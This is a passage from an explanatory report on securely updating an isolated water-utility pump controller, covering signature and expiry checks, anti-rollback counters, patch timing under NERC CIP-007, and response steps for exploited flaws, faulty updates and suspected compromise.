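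The signature on version 8 is valid, the hash matches, and the hardware type is right. Statement number 41 is higher than 40, and version 8 has a higher security number than version 7. The only reason the controller can reject the package is that statement 41 expired on 31 March. The program described in *Offline Updates* has a result code for this case and installs nothing.

A different clock, history or expiry period would change the result:

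| Situation on 1 June | Package on the stick | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Last accepted statement 40, clock correct | March, version 8 | Refuses it as expired |
| Last accepted statement 44 | March, version 8 | Refuses it because 41 is lower than 44 |
| Last accepted statement 40, clock stuck at 15 March | March, version 8 | Installs it, with the sensor fault |
| Last accepted statement 40, clock correct, but statements last a year | March, version 8 | Installs it, with the sensor fault |
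| Last accepted statement 40, clock set to 2030 | Current, version 9 | Refuses it as expired |

The utility should reserve changes to the controller's clock for someone other than the visiting technician. After driving two hours, the technician may be tempted to set the clock back so that the controller accepts the March package, which would defeat the date check.

The same rules can block a deliberate rollback from the recovery kit, because the stored statement for version 7 is old and has probably expired. The manufacturer can sign a new statement with a higher number that lists version 7 again. If version 7 also has a lower release counter than the installed version, staff have to use the offline keys to give it a higher one. Uptane describes this as cumbersome but recommends it over never raising the counter, which would leave every old version available to an attacker. The technician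 can use the firmware already in the kit and needs only the new statement, which is a small file.

### How long fixes wait

If a technician visits every 90 days, a fix released at a random time is installed 45 days later on average, and 90 at most. If the utility needs 14 days to test the fix first, the average rises to 59 days and the maximum to 104, because a fix released less than 14 days before a visit has to wait for the next one. Monthly visits reduce the average to 15 + 14 = 29 days.

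The next table shows what share of fixes would be in place before attackers had a working method, for four assumed times between a fix's release and the first attack.

| First attack after | Visits every 90 days, no testing | Every 90 days, 14 days of testing | Every 30 days, 14 days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 33% | 18% | 53% |
| 60 days | 67% | 51% | 100% |
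| 90 days | 100% | 84% | 100% |

The time attackers take to exploit a flaw varies widely. Stuxnet exploited flaws before the software's makers knew about them, and no schedule of visits helps against that. For other flaws, attackers can start from the fix, and Bishop Fox's experiment suggests that AI tools are speeding up that work. The experiment stopped well short of an attack, so it doesn't show how soon attackers would exploit a flaw in a pump controller, but it would be unwise to count on having 60 or 90 days. If attackers need only a week, even monthly visits are too infrequent, and the utility needs an emergency visit with a shorter test.

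How much isolation lowers this risk depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw. A flaw in the remote login is almost useless to an attacker if the controller has no connection, whether the fix is 5 or 100 days late. Isolation helps much less if a malicious file on a memory stick can trigger the flaw, or if the flaw is in the technician's laptop. The utility should patch the laptop and the transfer station much more often than the controller, because they handle files from outside and updating them doesn't require stopping a pump.

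### What industrial rules allow

NIST sets no deadline for industrial patches. Stouffer and colleagues advise operators to install them during planned outages and to decide in advance how to protect a vulnerable device until it is patched. Disconnecting the device is one way to protect it. They point out that not every manufacturer reports its vulnerabilities to CISA, so operators should also subscribe to the manufacturer's notices.

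The North American electricity industry has stricter rules. *CIP-007-7*, a standard from NERC, the body that oversees the grid's reliability, covers control systems whose failure could have a medium or high impact on the grid. Owners must evaluate newly released security patches at least every 35 days. After each evaluation, they have 35 days to install each relevant patch or to write or revise a dated plan for reducing the risk.

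A patch that comes out just after one evaluation can wait 70 days before the owner has to do anything. An owner who always uses the full time takes 17.5 + 35 = 52.5 days on average, longer than the 45-day average for quarterly visits without testing. The standard also sets no maximum length for a plan, and a senior manager at the company can approve an extension. The standard ensures that someone looks at every patch and takes responsibility for a delay, but it doesn't ensure a quick repair. This is sensible for isolated equipment, since the owner can plan to keep the device disconnected until the next planned stop.

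The standard requires owners to track patches only for systems that they can update and that still have a source of patches. An old controller whose manufacturer has closed is therefore exempt from this requirement, although its flaws remain.

The version now in force is CIP-007-6. Rosemond's *Security Patch Management* describes the same 35-day evaluations and mitigation plans under it. On 19 March 2026, the US energy regulator FERC approved a corrected successor, CIP-007-7.1, in its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The revision mainly accommodates virtual machines. It takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), and IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) gives the same date for Ontario. Companies can adopt it earlier.

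Water utilities don't have to follow these requirements, but they could adopt the 35-day evaluation with little effort. An employee can read the manufacturer's notices at the office and decide whether a fix justifies visiting the device early.

### Three emergencies on one pump controller

Staff should first make sure that customers will keep getting water, if necessary by running the pumps by hand. The right order for the remaining work depends on what has gone wrong. Stouffer and colleagues recommend a quick risk assessment before isolating equipment, because disconnecting it can disrupt operations. This pump controller stores its own rules for the tank, so the main effect of disconnecting it is that the control room can no longer see the water level.

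| Event | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw in the installed version | Disconnect | Look for signs of an intrusion | Update | Reconnect, if the station needs a connection |
| An update is faulty | Disconnect | Roll back | Stay offline until a corrected version arrives | Update |
| Someone may have compromised the controller | Disconnect | Replace it with a spare | Update the spare and change its passwords | Reconnect once the way in is closed |

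#### An exploited flaw

Staff should disconnect the controller first, because this works within minutes and doesn't depend on the manufacturer having a fix. If the controller is already offline, they should confirm that it still is and stop using memory sticks and laptops with it, except for one clean stick to bring in the fix. They should look for signs of an intrusion before updating, because an update could erase the evidence and leave an altered control program in place. If they find anything suspicious, they should treat the controller as compromised.

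Rolling back rarely helps unless the latest version introduced the flaw, because older versions usually have it too. If an attacker can exploit the flaw only over a network and the controller isn't connected to one, the update can wait for the next planned stop. If the manufacturer no longer issues fixes, the utility can keep the controller offline permanently or replace it.

#### A faulty update

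Version 8's false readings could overflow the tank, so staff should take over the pumps by hand as soon as they notice the fault. They should disconnect the controller from the network before returning to version 7, because the rollback brings back the security flaw in the remote login. Afterward, they have to check the settings and the control program as well as the firmware. They should also tell colleagues not to install version 8 at other stations.

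If the anti-rollback counter blocks version 7, the utility can ask the manufacturer for a signed exception or a repaired version 7.1. Switching to a spare controller may be quicker, but only if the spare's counter is still low enough to accept version 7. If the utility tried version 8 on the spare, that may have raised its counter, so staff should check it before relying on the spare. A utility with many stations could keep a second spare that it never uses for trials.

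#### A suspected compromise

Staff can't trust what a compromised controller reports about itself, including its version number. Uptane's guidance says that without special security hardware, it is difficult to be sure that a compromised device can be updated remotely and securely. It recommends that carmakers update compromised vehicles by hand, and the same caution applies to the pump controller.

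Stouffer and colleagues note that operators must choose between restoring service quickly and preserving evidence. A spare controller largely removes that conflict, because the pumps can run on the new unit while investigators examine the old one. If the utility has no spare, staff should copy the controller's memory and logs, then rewrite the firmware through the protected recovery image or an external programmer, because the ordinary update function runs on firmware that the intruder may have changed.

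A spare that replaces a compromised controller should get the current firmware, since an older version would bring back known vulnerabilities. The exception is when the current version is suspect, for example because an attacker may have tampered with it before the manufacturer signed it. The control program should come from a backup made before the intrusion, and an engineer should read through it before loading it. The spare also needs different passwords and keys from the controller it replaces.

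At an isolated station, the attack probably came in on a memory stick or a laptop, or through a connection nobody knew about. Staff have to find out which before reconnecting anything or using the same laptop on the spare. They should also inspect every other station where the laptop or stick has been used.
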